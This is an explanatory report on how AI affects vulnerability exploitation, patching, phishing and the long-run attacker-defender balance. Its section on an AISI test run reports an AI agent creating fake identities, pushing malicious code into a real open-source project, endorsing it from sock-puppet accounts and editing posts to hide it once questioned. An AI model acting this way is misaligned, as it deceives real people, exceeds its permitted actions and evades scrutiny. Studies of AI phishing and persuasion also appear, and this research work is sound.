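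In 2024, Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them at $3.52 a run, according to Patch Day Alert's *The patch window went negative. Now what?*. Later models can exploit harder flaws. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, collects several results. On CVE-Bench, a set of critical flaws from real software, the best agents at first succeeded 13% of the time. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In an Anthropic test on flaws in an old version of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

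These tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw that somebody has already identified, not how quickly it can identify the flaw from a patch alone. The best public evidence for that step is exploit_agent, which did both without human help. Exploits written quickly don't always work, as shown by the many broken PHP exploits that appeared in October.

AI can also help attackers before a patch exists. In May 2026, Google reported the first criminal zero-day exploit that it judged to have been developed with AI. Owners can't patch such a flaw until the supplier produces a fix, so they have to rely on other defences against the first attacks. Google's judgement doesn't establish that a skilled person couldn't have developed the exploit without AI.

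Once a flaw is public, an attacker also needs to find the machines that still have it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, described a lone operator who automated the search for systems with newly disclosed flaws. As with ARTEX, automation lets one person check far more organisations, so a small company can no longer count on being overlooked.

### How long owners take to install patches

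The largest public data set on patching comes from Qualys, which supplied figures for Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. It covers more than a billion cases over four years, where a case is one flaw on one machine. It includes only flaws in CISA's catalogue. The table shows the share of cases still unpatched after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October.

| Time since CISA's listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
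| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Owners therefore did worse in 2025 than in 2024, although the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days. That median covers only fixed cases. The number of cases grew by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million, and owners could not keep up. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that only automation can close the gap, not extra staff, tools or process improvements. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells such automation. The data only partly support the argument. The share unpatched after a week has barely moved in four years, but the share unpatched after four weeks fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024.

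More patches are likely as AI finds more flaws. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) advises organisations to prepare for an influx.

The averages also don't show the large differences between types of system. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws, which may not be typical. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives Verizon's 2025 figures for edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet.

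| Type of system | How long patching takes |
| --- | --- |
| Laptops and other user devices | Median consistently under 14 days |
| Firewalls, remote-access gateways and other edge devices | Median 32 days; only about 54% of flaws fully fixed during the year |
| Servers and core network equipment | Medians of 116, 125, 231 and 232 days for four of the flaws |
| Products the supplier no longer supports | Usually never, because there is no patch |

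User devices are patched quickly because most organisations already have software that updates them automatically. Servers may have to wait for scheduled downtime, and some machines have no clear owner. For one flaw in Spring, a widely used framework for business software, the median time to patch was 49 days but the mean was 266. Less urgent flaws take even longer to patch. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* estimates that most large organisations need about five months to halve their number of open flaws, whether or not attackers are exploiting them.

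Qualys also claims that defenders lost to attackers on 88% of the 52 flaws. It counts a loss whenever the average owner patched later than the first known attack anywhere in the world. Most owners were not the first victim, so many could have patched "too late" by this measure without being attacked.

Edge devices are more exposed than their median suggests. Mandiant reports that they often run for long periods without a restart, get patches late and are sometimes missing from security teams' device lists. Many can't run ordinary security software, so intruders are hard to spot. Attackers can therefore keep using old flaws in these devices without needing new ones.

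Statistics on how quickly flaws are exploited and patched largely omit unsupported devices. Google excludes end-of-life products from its count of zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), so an attack on an old router that will never get a patch is not counted, even though its owner has no patch to install either. CISA has ordered civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices by August 2027, but Patch Day Alert expects some agencies to miss the deadline because they lack the money for replacements. The order does not cover the outdated copies of curl in cars and dishwashers.

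### What CERT-EU advises

CERT-EU told the organisations it serves to reduce the number of systems attackers can reach by closing unneeded internet-facing services, retiring old systems and dividing their networks so that an intruder can't move freely. These measures also help against zero-days, since an attacker can't exploit a service that has been shut down.

CERT-EU recommends fixing critical flaws in exposed systems within days. It puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days and says they cannot safely skip testing, staging and plans for undoing a patch. Organisations can meet the shorter deadline for critical flaws only by choosing which patches to hurry. Qualys counted 48,172 newly published vulnerabilities in 2025, of which 357 were remotely exploitable, had a working public exploit and were under attack. Most organisations use only some of the affected products,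 so their urgent lists should be shorter, but nobody knows in advance which flaws will be on them.

CERT-EU had built a penetration-testing system from publicly available models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Separate agents look for different kinds of flaw and record what they find in a shared store. The system drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw and can propose the change to the program's code. CERT-EU says it consistently found real flaws in applications already in use and reported them all to the maintainers. It has not published how many it found or how many of the drafted patches worked. It is also adding AI to its vulnerability handling, research on attackers and incident response, but wants people to keep control of decisions about exploitation and disclosure.

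### Patches that break things

The main objection to patching within days is that a bad patch can do the same kind of damage as an attack. A patch that stops a hospital's records system harms patients even if nobody was going to attack, and only about 1.5% of published flaws have a known attack, according to ZeroDayClock, whose count is broader than CISA's. Patches written by AI may add to the problem. Patch Day Alert cites an independent test of Snyk's automatic repair tool in which 76% of the fixes were accurate and 5.3% broke something that had worked.

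Releasing a patch in stages limits the damage if the patch is faulty. An organisation with 10,000 machines might patch 100 on the first day, another 1,000 on the second and the rest on the third, as long as nothing goes wrong. A patch that fails immediately then disrupts 1% of the machines instead of all of them, and most machines wait only two extra days. By Google's figures, between 12% and 29% of the flaws first attacked after a patch would be under attack by then. That is a considerable risk for an exposed firewall, but small compared with the risk of waiting the usual month or two. Staging works less well for an organisation with only one copy of a critical system, because it has nothing to try the patch on unless it builds a test copy.

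Automatic updates install patches without waiting for someone to approve each one, and the short patching times for user devices suggest that this works. They also require trust in the supplier, which attackers abused in March when they compromised Trivy. Checking signatures and releasing updates in stages reduces this risk, though an attacker who stole the supplier's signing keys could still get past the signature check.

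Temporary shielding, also called virtual patching, protects a system while its owner tests the real patch. A filter in front of the system blocks requests that look like the known attack, without changing the program itself. CERT-EU says shared security services can deploy such filters in hours rather than weeks. A filter can also block legitimate customers, but the owner can switch it off more easily than undo a patch.

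A filter blocks only the attacks it can detect, and an attacker may find a variant it misses. It also doesn't stop someone who reaches the system by another route, such as a compromised laptop inside the network. Qualys recommends shielding servers that take weeks or months to patch and isolating vulnerable machines, but still treats the patch as the definitive fix. For an unsupported device, the definitive fix is to replace it.

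## Whether attackers turn to social engineering

A fully patched system still has users whom an attacker can deceive. According to the displacement claim, attackers will turn to deceiving people as software flaws become scarcer or harder to exploit. If so, better software testing would protect organisations less than it seems to, because attackers would replace some of the attacks it prevents with fake emails and phone calls.

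The argument depends on costs. Suppose a criminal expects to make $12,000 by breaking into a company. The costs in this table are invented and include failed attempts.

| Situation | Cost of a break-in through a flaw | Cost of a break-in through deception | What pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $10,000 | $15,000 | Flaws only |
| Flaws become scarcer | $80,000 | $15,000 | Neither |
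| AI makes both routes cheaper | $2,000 | $3,000 | Both |
| Flaws become scarcer and AI makes both routes cheaper | $16,000 | $3,000 | Deception only |

In the second row, the criminal gives up because deception would cost more than the company is worth to them. The same criminal would switch to deception if the company were worth $20,000, so displacement happens only where the second-best route is still profitable.

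The third row gives the rival view, that AI makes it easier both to exploit flaws and to deceive people, so both kinds of attack grow. Each could then keep its share of a much larger total. The two views are compatible, as the last row shows. Displacement would be strongest if defenders used AI to remove flaws while attackers used it to deceive people.

### How intruders got in

If attackers had already begun to shift from exploits to social engineering, the share of break-ins that rely on deception should be rising and the share that rely on exploits falling. Among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Email phishing, in which a fake message is used to steal a password or deliver malicious software, fell from 22% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Stolen credentials fell from 16% in 2024 to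 9% in 2025.

Voice phishing, or deceiving people over the phone, rose to second place, at 11%. In one 2025 campaign, callers persuaded employees to hand over their passwords and approve an attacker-controlled version of a business application. Another group phoned help desks and pretended to be employees who needed a new password or a change to their second login step.

Email and voice phishing together made up 17% of the 2025 cases. Email phishing made up 14% a year earlier, and that figure leaves out phone calls, so deception as a whole may not have grown. Attackers seem to have moved from email to phone calls. Mandiant notes that automated defences are much worse at stopping a live conversation than a fake email.

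Verizon's annual breach report shows the opposite of displacement. Exploits started 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that stolen credentials, which had led in every previous edition, accounted for 13%. Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploits more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). That fits the cost argument, since a flaw that stays open for months takes little effort to exploit.

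Both sources also leave things out. Verizon's 13% covers only the first recorded step of a breach. Stolen credentials played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork (2026), which sells password management. Mandiant counts some deception under other categories. Its "other" group includes fake web pages that trick people into running harmful commands on their own computers, and most of its malicious insiders were North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities.

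The best support for displacement comes from comparing types of system rather than years. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's figures for break-ins to cloud services, where the supplier usually patches much of the software for its customers.

| Way in, 2025 | All Mandiant cases | Cloud cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
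| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Break-in at another company | 5% | 17% |

Deception accounts for 38% of the cloud cases and exploits for 6%, which roughly fits the displacement claim for places where customers leave few flaws open. But two criminal groups that specialise in phone calls carried out much of the voice phishing. Anyone with the right login can also get into a cloud account from anywhere, so attackers would probably go after logins even if flaws were plentiful.

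These figures cannot show what happens once flaws become scarce, because flaws were not yet scarce in 2025. Mandiant's data end in December 2025. Verizon's end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That was six months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### The maintainer of axios

In March 2026, attackers deceived one person and thereby reached a very large number of programs through axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Techzine reports that axios is downloaded more than 300 million times a week and attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that had previously targeted cryptocurrency companies.

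Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, published an account of the attack. The programmer known as Solar Designer (2026) copied parts of it to a security mailing list. The attackers impersonated other people, set up a fake workspace on the messaging service Slack and arranged a meeting on Microsoft Teams. They got malicious software onto Saayman's computer that gave them remote control of it, and used his credentials to publish two new versions of axios on npm.

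VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says* (2026) reports that the first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and the second at about 01:00, and that both were gone by 03:15. Each version pulled in another package, which installed a remote-control program on Windows, macOS or Linux. At 300 million downloads a week, Axios averages about five million every three hours. Only pipelines that accepted the newest version would have received the malicious code, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

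No penetration test of axios on 30 March could have prevented this, because the attackers didn't exploit a flaw in the package. They used a real maintainer's login to publish new releases containing their code. A dependency check in a user's pipeline would also have missed the malicious versions until somebody reported them.

SANS (2026), a security training organisation, says that users were protected if they had pinned axios to an exact version or blocked the scripts that packages run automatically during installation. Datadog Security Labs (2026) recommends a waiting period before a pipeline accepts any new release. Even a one-day wait would have been enough in this case. However, a waiting period also delays security fixes. A team could exempt urgent fixes, but attackers could then describe a malicious release as one.

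The axios case shows that deception can be worth a lot of effort when one person's login reaches millions of machines. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because nothing indicates that the group first looked for a flaw and failed to find one. The attack came 12 days after the malicious release of Trivy, but Datadog Security Labs considers the two campaigns unrelated. The Trivy attackers reached much the same kind of target in the same month by exploiting badly configured automation rather than deceiving a person.

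### An AI agent that pressured a maintainer

Four months later, an AI model tried to deceive a maintainer during a test run by AISI. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 25 to 28 July 2026, when it was comparing two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the models' public versions.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, proposed the change and, according to The Record, endorsed it from the fake accounts. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping they or their AI coding tools would run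 its code.

A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 17 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so dividing them by Mythos 5's 43 runs would give a misleading rate.

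Here an agent with a hard technical problem turned to deceiving people, which is the closest thing to displacement that anyone has directly observed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards deception. But agents also deceived people in some runs where they had everything they needed, so difficulty is only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people.

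According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This made no difference to the maintainer, and a criminal could deliberately instruct an agent to do the same thing.

The maintainers of axios and of the project in the AISI test faced different kinds of deception. Mythos 5 submitted code for approval, and a reviewer who could read the code rejected it. The axios attackers took over the maintainer's computer, so they did not need anyone to approve their code.

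### Persuasion experiments

Whether AI makes deception easier depends on how well it persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, then rated it again. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

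In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a group that had chatted about something else, participants gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers, so the model was about three times as effective.

Stealing a password is a different task from persuading these participants, who had agreed to a conversation, were paid for it and typically spent 10 to 14 minutes on it. They were deciding what to do with a small sum they had just been given, and the charity was real. An employee who receives an unexpected request for a password has reason to be suspicious, can ignore it and may have had training. Even if the employee gives the password away, a second login step may keep the attacker out.

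The AI's advantage depended on the speed and length of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. An AI that impersonates a colleague in a chat has to keep to similar limits, because nobody types 300 words in a second. It would then match the best human persuaders rather than beat them, but an attacker could run hundreds of copies at once.

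Defenders should worry more that the number of factual claims predicted how far people changed their minds, and that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants largely couldn't tell which were which. The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but an attacker needs someone to believe a story for only a few minutes.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a real scam. It studies romance-baiting, in which a swindler builds an emotional bond before asking for something. Participants chatted with a human partner and an AI partner, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. They also trusted the AI more, although some briefly doubted that it was a person.

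### Phishing trials

The largest trial of personalised AI phishing took place at a university with 7,741 employees. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only email addresses. Their program searched the web for each address, had language models summarise what it found about the person, and wrote an email based on the summary. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing for each.

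| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails because it divides those clicks by the emails sent.)

In the study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate among similar people by a factor of about one and a half to two. The researchers conclude that it almost tripled the rate, but their comparison overstates the effect because only people with some public information online could get a personalised email, while most generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less. The lower estimate uses the click rates of 600 people who had public information but were sent generic emails. Averaged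 across the groups, about 7% of them clicked on the AI's generic email and 5% on the human one.

The AI got clicks from about 12% of the people with little or moderate public information about them, but only 6% of those with the most. With more material, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details.

The AI's main advantage was its price, at about three cents an email, or 30 cents a click. If the researcher's time cost $60 an hour, the handmade emails cost $7 each, or about $29 a click. A criminal targeting one executive might still pay for handmade emails, but for a thousand ordinary employees the AI costs about a hundredth as much per click. This supports the rival view that deception gets cheaper whatever happens to software flaws.

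A smaller trial found no gap between AI and human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 54% for emails from a fully automated system, 54% for those from human experts and 12% for a control email. With about 25 people in each group, the exact match between AI and experts is partly luck. The two trials used different participants and models, so their click rates are not comparable.

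Some features of the university trial probably lowered the click rate. Its models were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, said in its press release *AI Goes Phishing* that it expects stronger models to do better. The employees had also received a warning a week before the emails began. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which an attacker couldn't do. An attacker would also need more than a click to steal a password.

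In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make a message believable. They showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details and unusual channels made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers don't predict what they would do with a real inbox.

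There is less evidence on deception by phone, although that is the kind that has been growing. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system that connects a language model to synthetic speech and a phone line. In controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues, ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information at "substantial rates", according to the paper.

### Stolen accounts in Taiwan

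Attackers can also get into an account by guessing a weak password or reusing a stolen one, which takes neither a new exploit nor deception. ARTEX's users relied partly on stolen passwords, and a team of AI agents took over accounts when it attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026.

Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Dream, an Israeli security company, published its findings on 12 August and that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the next day. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) dates the campaign to 1–4 July. Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* says it began on 20 July and attributes that date to the ministry. The earlier dates are better supported because Tenable gives a detailed sequence of 12 waves of attack over those four days.

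The agents started from one government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The head of Taiwan's network information centre thought it was the first known fully automated attack on a government. The ministry instead described a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Tenable suspects an operator linked to China, but Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the ministry's statement did not mention China.

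Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents "invented nothing new". Every confirmed entry point resulted from familiar failures in how the systems handled identities and requests from other programs. The published accounts mention attacks on credentials but no deceived employees, so the case does not support the claim that attackers are turning to social engineering. It does show that a government that installs every patch can still have its records stolen, because patches don't fix weak or stolen passwords.

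### Defences that do not depend on spotting a fake

Training people to recognise fakes can't protect an organisation on its own. Suppose 50 employees each receive a convincing email, and each has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If training halves the click rate to 5%, the chance that nobody clicks is still only about 8%. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend both training and technical safeguards that limit the damage after somebody makes a mistake.

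AI filters can remove some of the emails first. In the smaller phishing trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives on 381 emails. That is encouraging, but a large company receives far more than 381 emails a day, and email filters don't stop phone calls.

Phishing-resistant login protects people even after they have fallen for a fake site. The employee's phone or hardware key holds a secret that never leaves the device. At login, the device signs a one-time request that includes the website's address. A fake site has a different address, so the signature it collects is useless on the real one, and the employee has no password to give away. Stolen credentials play a part in 39% of breaches, so phishing-resistant login also helps against intruders who first got in through a flaw.

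An attacker can still bypass the login. The callers in Mandiant's cases asked help desks to reset it, or persuaded employees who had logged in properly to approve a malicious application. In the axios attack, the intruders controlled the maintainer's computer and could have used any session already open on it.

A help desk can counter a fake caller with a call-back, which means ending the call and ringing the employee on a number already on file. Staff don't have to judge whether the voice was real, so the check works even against a perfect imitation. It fails if the attacker has already changed the number, so a request to change contact details needs its own check. The British contact centre that changed a customer's email address for a stranger could have sent a confirmation to the old address first.

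An organisation can require a second person, on a separate device, to approve actions that could do great damage, such as publishing a package or making a large payment. With this rule, the axios attackers would have had to deceive two maintainers. But many open-source projects have only one active maintainer, and a second approver who clicks "yes" out of habit adds little protection. Approvals can also be faked, as endorsements were in the AISI test. Because an agent can create as many supporters as it likes, an approval should count only if it comes from someone the project already knows.

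Some attacks will get past all of these checks. Google (2026) advises organisations to monitor accounts continuously for unusual behaviour, such as suddenly downloading thousands of records. Organisations may have little time to react, because Mandiant has seen one group break in and pass its access to another within 30 seconds. A strange login that triggers only a minor alert can therefore lead to a serious intrusion before anybody reads the alert.

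## Arguments about who holds the long-run advantage

The main argument that defenders will win in the long run depends on the possibility that attackers could run out of software flaws, although they will always find people to deceive. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin expects AI searches for flaws to favour defenders eventually, after a rough 2026 and 2027.

### From sparse to dense searching

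Chauvin argues that before AI, skilled labour was so scarce that attackers and defenders each searched only a small part of the world's code. They rarely looked in the same places, so defenders missed most of the flaws that attackers found. Chauvin calls this sparse sampling and contrasts it with dense sampling, in which AI makes it cheap to search nearly all code. Once defenders have found almost every flaw, attackers have few left to use.

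Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker knows ten of them. If defenders independently find and fix 10% of the program's flaws, the attacker will have nine left on average, compared with one if they fix 90%.

But an attacker may need only one flaw. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of being fixed, the chance that all ten are fixed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker still has a usable flaw about two times in three. To cut that to one time in twenty, defenders would have to fix about 99.5% of the 1,000 flaws.

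Chauvin guesses that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzing, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model can find as many old, severe flaws in the same code. The evidence so far is mixed. A later model found far fewer flaws in Firefox than Mythos Preview had, but a later scan of curl found more.

The guess is hard to check because nobody knows how many flaws there were to begin with. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after a thorough review. A reviewed program of a million lines could therefore have from 30 to 2,000 bugs, only some of them vulnerabilities.

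### When both sides search more

The example above holds the attacker at ten flaws, but attackers have AI too. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) lets both sides increase their effort. If the attacker finds A of a program's N flaws, and the defender independently finds and fixes D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D) / N flaws left. The table applies this formula to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides find the same number.

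| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's flaws that the defender also finds | Left for the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If an attacker and a defender find flaws at the same rate, more searching helps the attacker until each has found half of them, and helps the defender after that. In software with 1,000 flaws, the number that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't peaks at 250. If the attacker finds flaws twice as fast as the defender, the peak is 500, but the attacker still ends up with no usable flaws once the defender has found them all.

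Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore predict much the same sequence as Chauvin, but for a different reason. In their model, attackers gain at first because the two sides find different flaws, whereas Chauvin expects a rough period because owners are slow to install fixes. Faster patching would shorten the period Chauvin expects but would not help with flaws that only attackers have found.

Garfinkel and Dafoe explicitly assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They also count a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, which assumes the defender will patch it.

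### How often two people find the same flaw

If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. If half of the ten flaws an attacker has found are among the 100 that a defender fixes, the attacker loses five instead of one. An attacker who deliberately searches where the defender doesn't would lose none.

Two studies from 2017, before AI searches were common, measured how often different parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked how often somebody else found and disclosed the same flaw. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used records of more than 2,600 flaws to count how often two different parties reported the same one.

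| Data | Share that someone else also found |
| --- | --- |
| RAND, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| RAND, within a year | 5.76% |
| RAND, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues, all data | 12.7% |

(The figures from Herr and colleagues come from their revised version of October 2017. The July version was slightly too high for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own fuzzing system had generated.)

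Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that RAND's data set is small and possibly unusual, and that public disclosure is not the same as discovery by an adversary. The second objection matters to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. However, RAND measured almost exactly what Chauvin's argument needs, how often the public finds a flaw that somebody is secretly holding. At RAND's rate of 5.76% a year, an attacker with ten flaws would lose about one every 21 months. The average exploit in the collection lasted 6.9 years.

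These numbers fit Chauvin's description of sparse searching. They also support Eric Rescorla's argument, which Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws because attackers probably know about different ones.

Different people now seem to find the same bugs much more often, at least among those who report what they find. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. He said most are correct and duplicates arrive every day, which "never happened before". The kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers often find the same AI-detected bug on the same day. Torvalds, who leads Linux development, calls such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's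 *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

Nobody has published a rate to compare with the 2017 figures, and the larger number of reports would by itself produce some increase in duplicates. Attackers can also avoid the overlap. Chauvin says they already concentrate on code that nobody fuzzes, and they could use a different model or look for kinds of flaw that the common tools miss.

When attackers and defenders find many of the same flaws, defenders benefit only if they fix them first. When only 1% of secret flaws became public within 90 days, leaving a reported flaw unfixed for three months carried little risk. If anyone with the same model can find the flaw in an afternoon, the thousands of unfixed Project Glasswing findings are more dangerous than the old rates imply.

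### What happens when owners do not install the fixes

In the example with 1,000 flaws, a defender who fixes 900 leaves the attacker with one on average, but only on machines whose owners install every fix. Each fix reveals the flaw it corrects, so the attacker can learn about all 900. Against a machine with none of the fixes, the attacker goes from ten usable flaws to 901, counting the 900 revealed and the one still secret.

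This is an upper limit, because many flaws are too hard or too unprofitable to exploit. Chauvin compares about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with about 240 that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws. He expects the gap to close as AI writes more of the exploits, but VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026 showed little sign of that. If the gap does not close, the transition should be milder than he fears.

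A single campaign can still do a lot of damage. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. The agents first ran code on a real target in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

Chauvin's long-run optimism depends on finding flaws before release, when attackers have no old copies to target. That would help new programs first. Old versions would remain vulnerable until somebody updated or replaced them, so the rough period for cars and industrial equipment is likely to last well beyond 2027.

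### When programmers keep adding flaws

Under fairly weak conditions, repeated testing and fixing eventually removes every flaw from a finite stock. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves this for attacks on AI systems, and the mathematics carries over to ordinary software by analogy. If each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding each remaining flaw, and every fix works and lasts, then ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to remove all N flaws with probability 1 − δ. For example, 100 rounds are enough to remove 1,000 flaws with 95% confidence if each flaw has a 10% chance of being found per round.

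The condition that fails most easily is that every flaw has some chance of being found. More rounds of testing do not help if a tool cannot detect a flaw at all. Chauvin thinks severe flaws are usually easy to spot in source code, but lists exceptions, including race conditions (errors that depend on the exact order of events) and weaknesses in encryption protocols.

The result also changes if the stock of flaws keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that defenders can then fix each flaw eventually and still have at least one unfixed at every moment. AI could make the stock grow faster by writing more code. If programmers introduce 100 flaws a year and testing catches 80% before release, 20 reach users. If AI doubles the amount of code without making it safer, testing has to catch 90% to keep that number at 20.

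In a model by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers who know about an unpatched flaw draw in others. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the rate at which defenders discover a given flaw exceeds the growth rate of the attackers. The defenders' spare patching capacity, or how many more flaws they can patch in a year than programmers add, must also exceed that growth rate.

The researchers found that speeding up AI attack and defence by the same factor could make defenders less safe. The invented numbers below show one way this can happen.

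| Rate per year | Before AI | After AI doubles both sides' abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each attacker draws in others | 5 | 10 |
| Each attacker uses the flaw and leaves | 3 | 3 |
| Growth rate of attackers | 2 | 7 |
| Defender discovers a given flaw | 3 | 6 |
| Spare patching capacity, with 100 new flaws a year | 4 | 108 |

Attacker growth is one rate minus another, so doubling only the first rate more than triples growth. Patching keeps up easily, but discovery falls behind. The average then becomes infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.

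Real attackers can't multiply forever, and in a second version of the model, where their interest fades, the average stays finite. The infinite average in the first version therefore matters less than the warning about bottlenecks. With a fixed budget, the best policy in the model is to match the discovery rate to the spare patching capacity. Anthropic's open-source search is far from that balance, and more searching would mostly lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws.

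### Where the fuzzing precedent fails

The history of fuzzing, which optimists often cite, does show that defenders can benefit from a tool that people feared would help attackers.

The record of fuzzing is much weaker evidence that flaws run out, because fuzzing has never covered software thoroughly. Chauvin points out that it takes a lot of labour to set up for each program and reaches only a small part of the code in many critical projects. It is also almost useless for network protocols and for many kinds of flaw.

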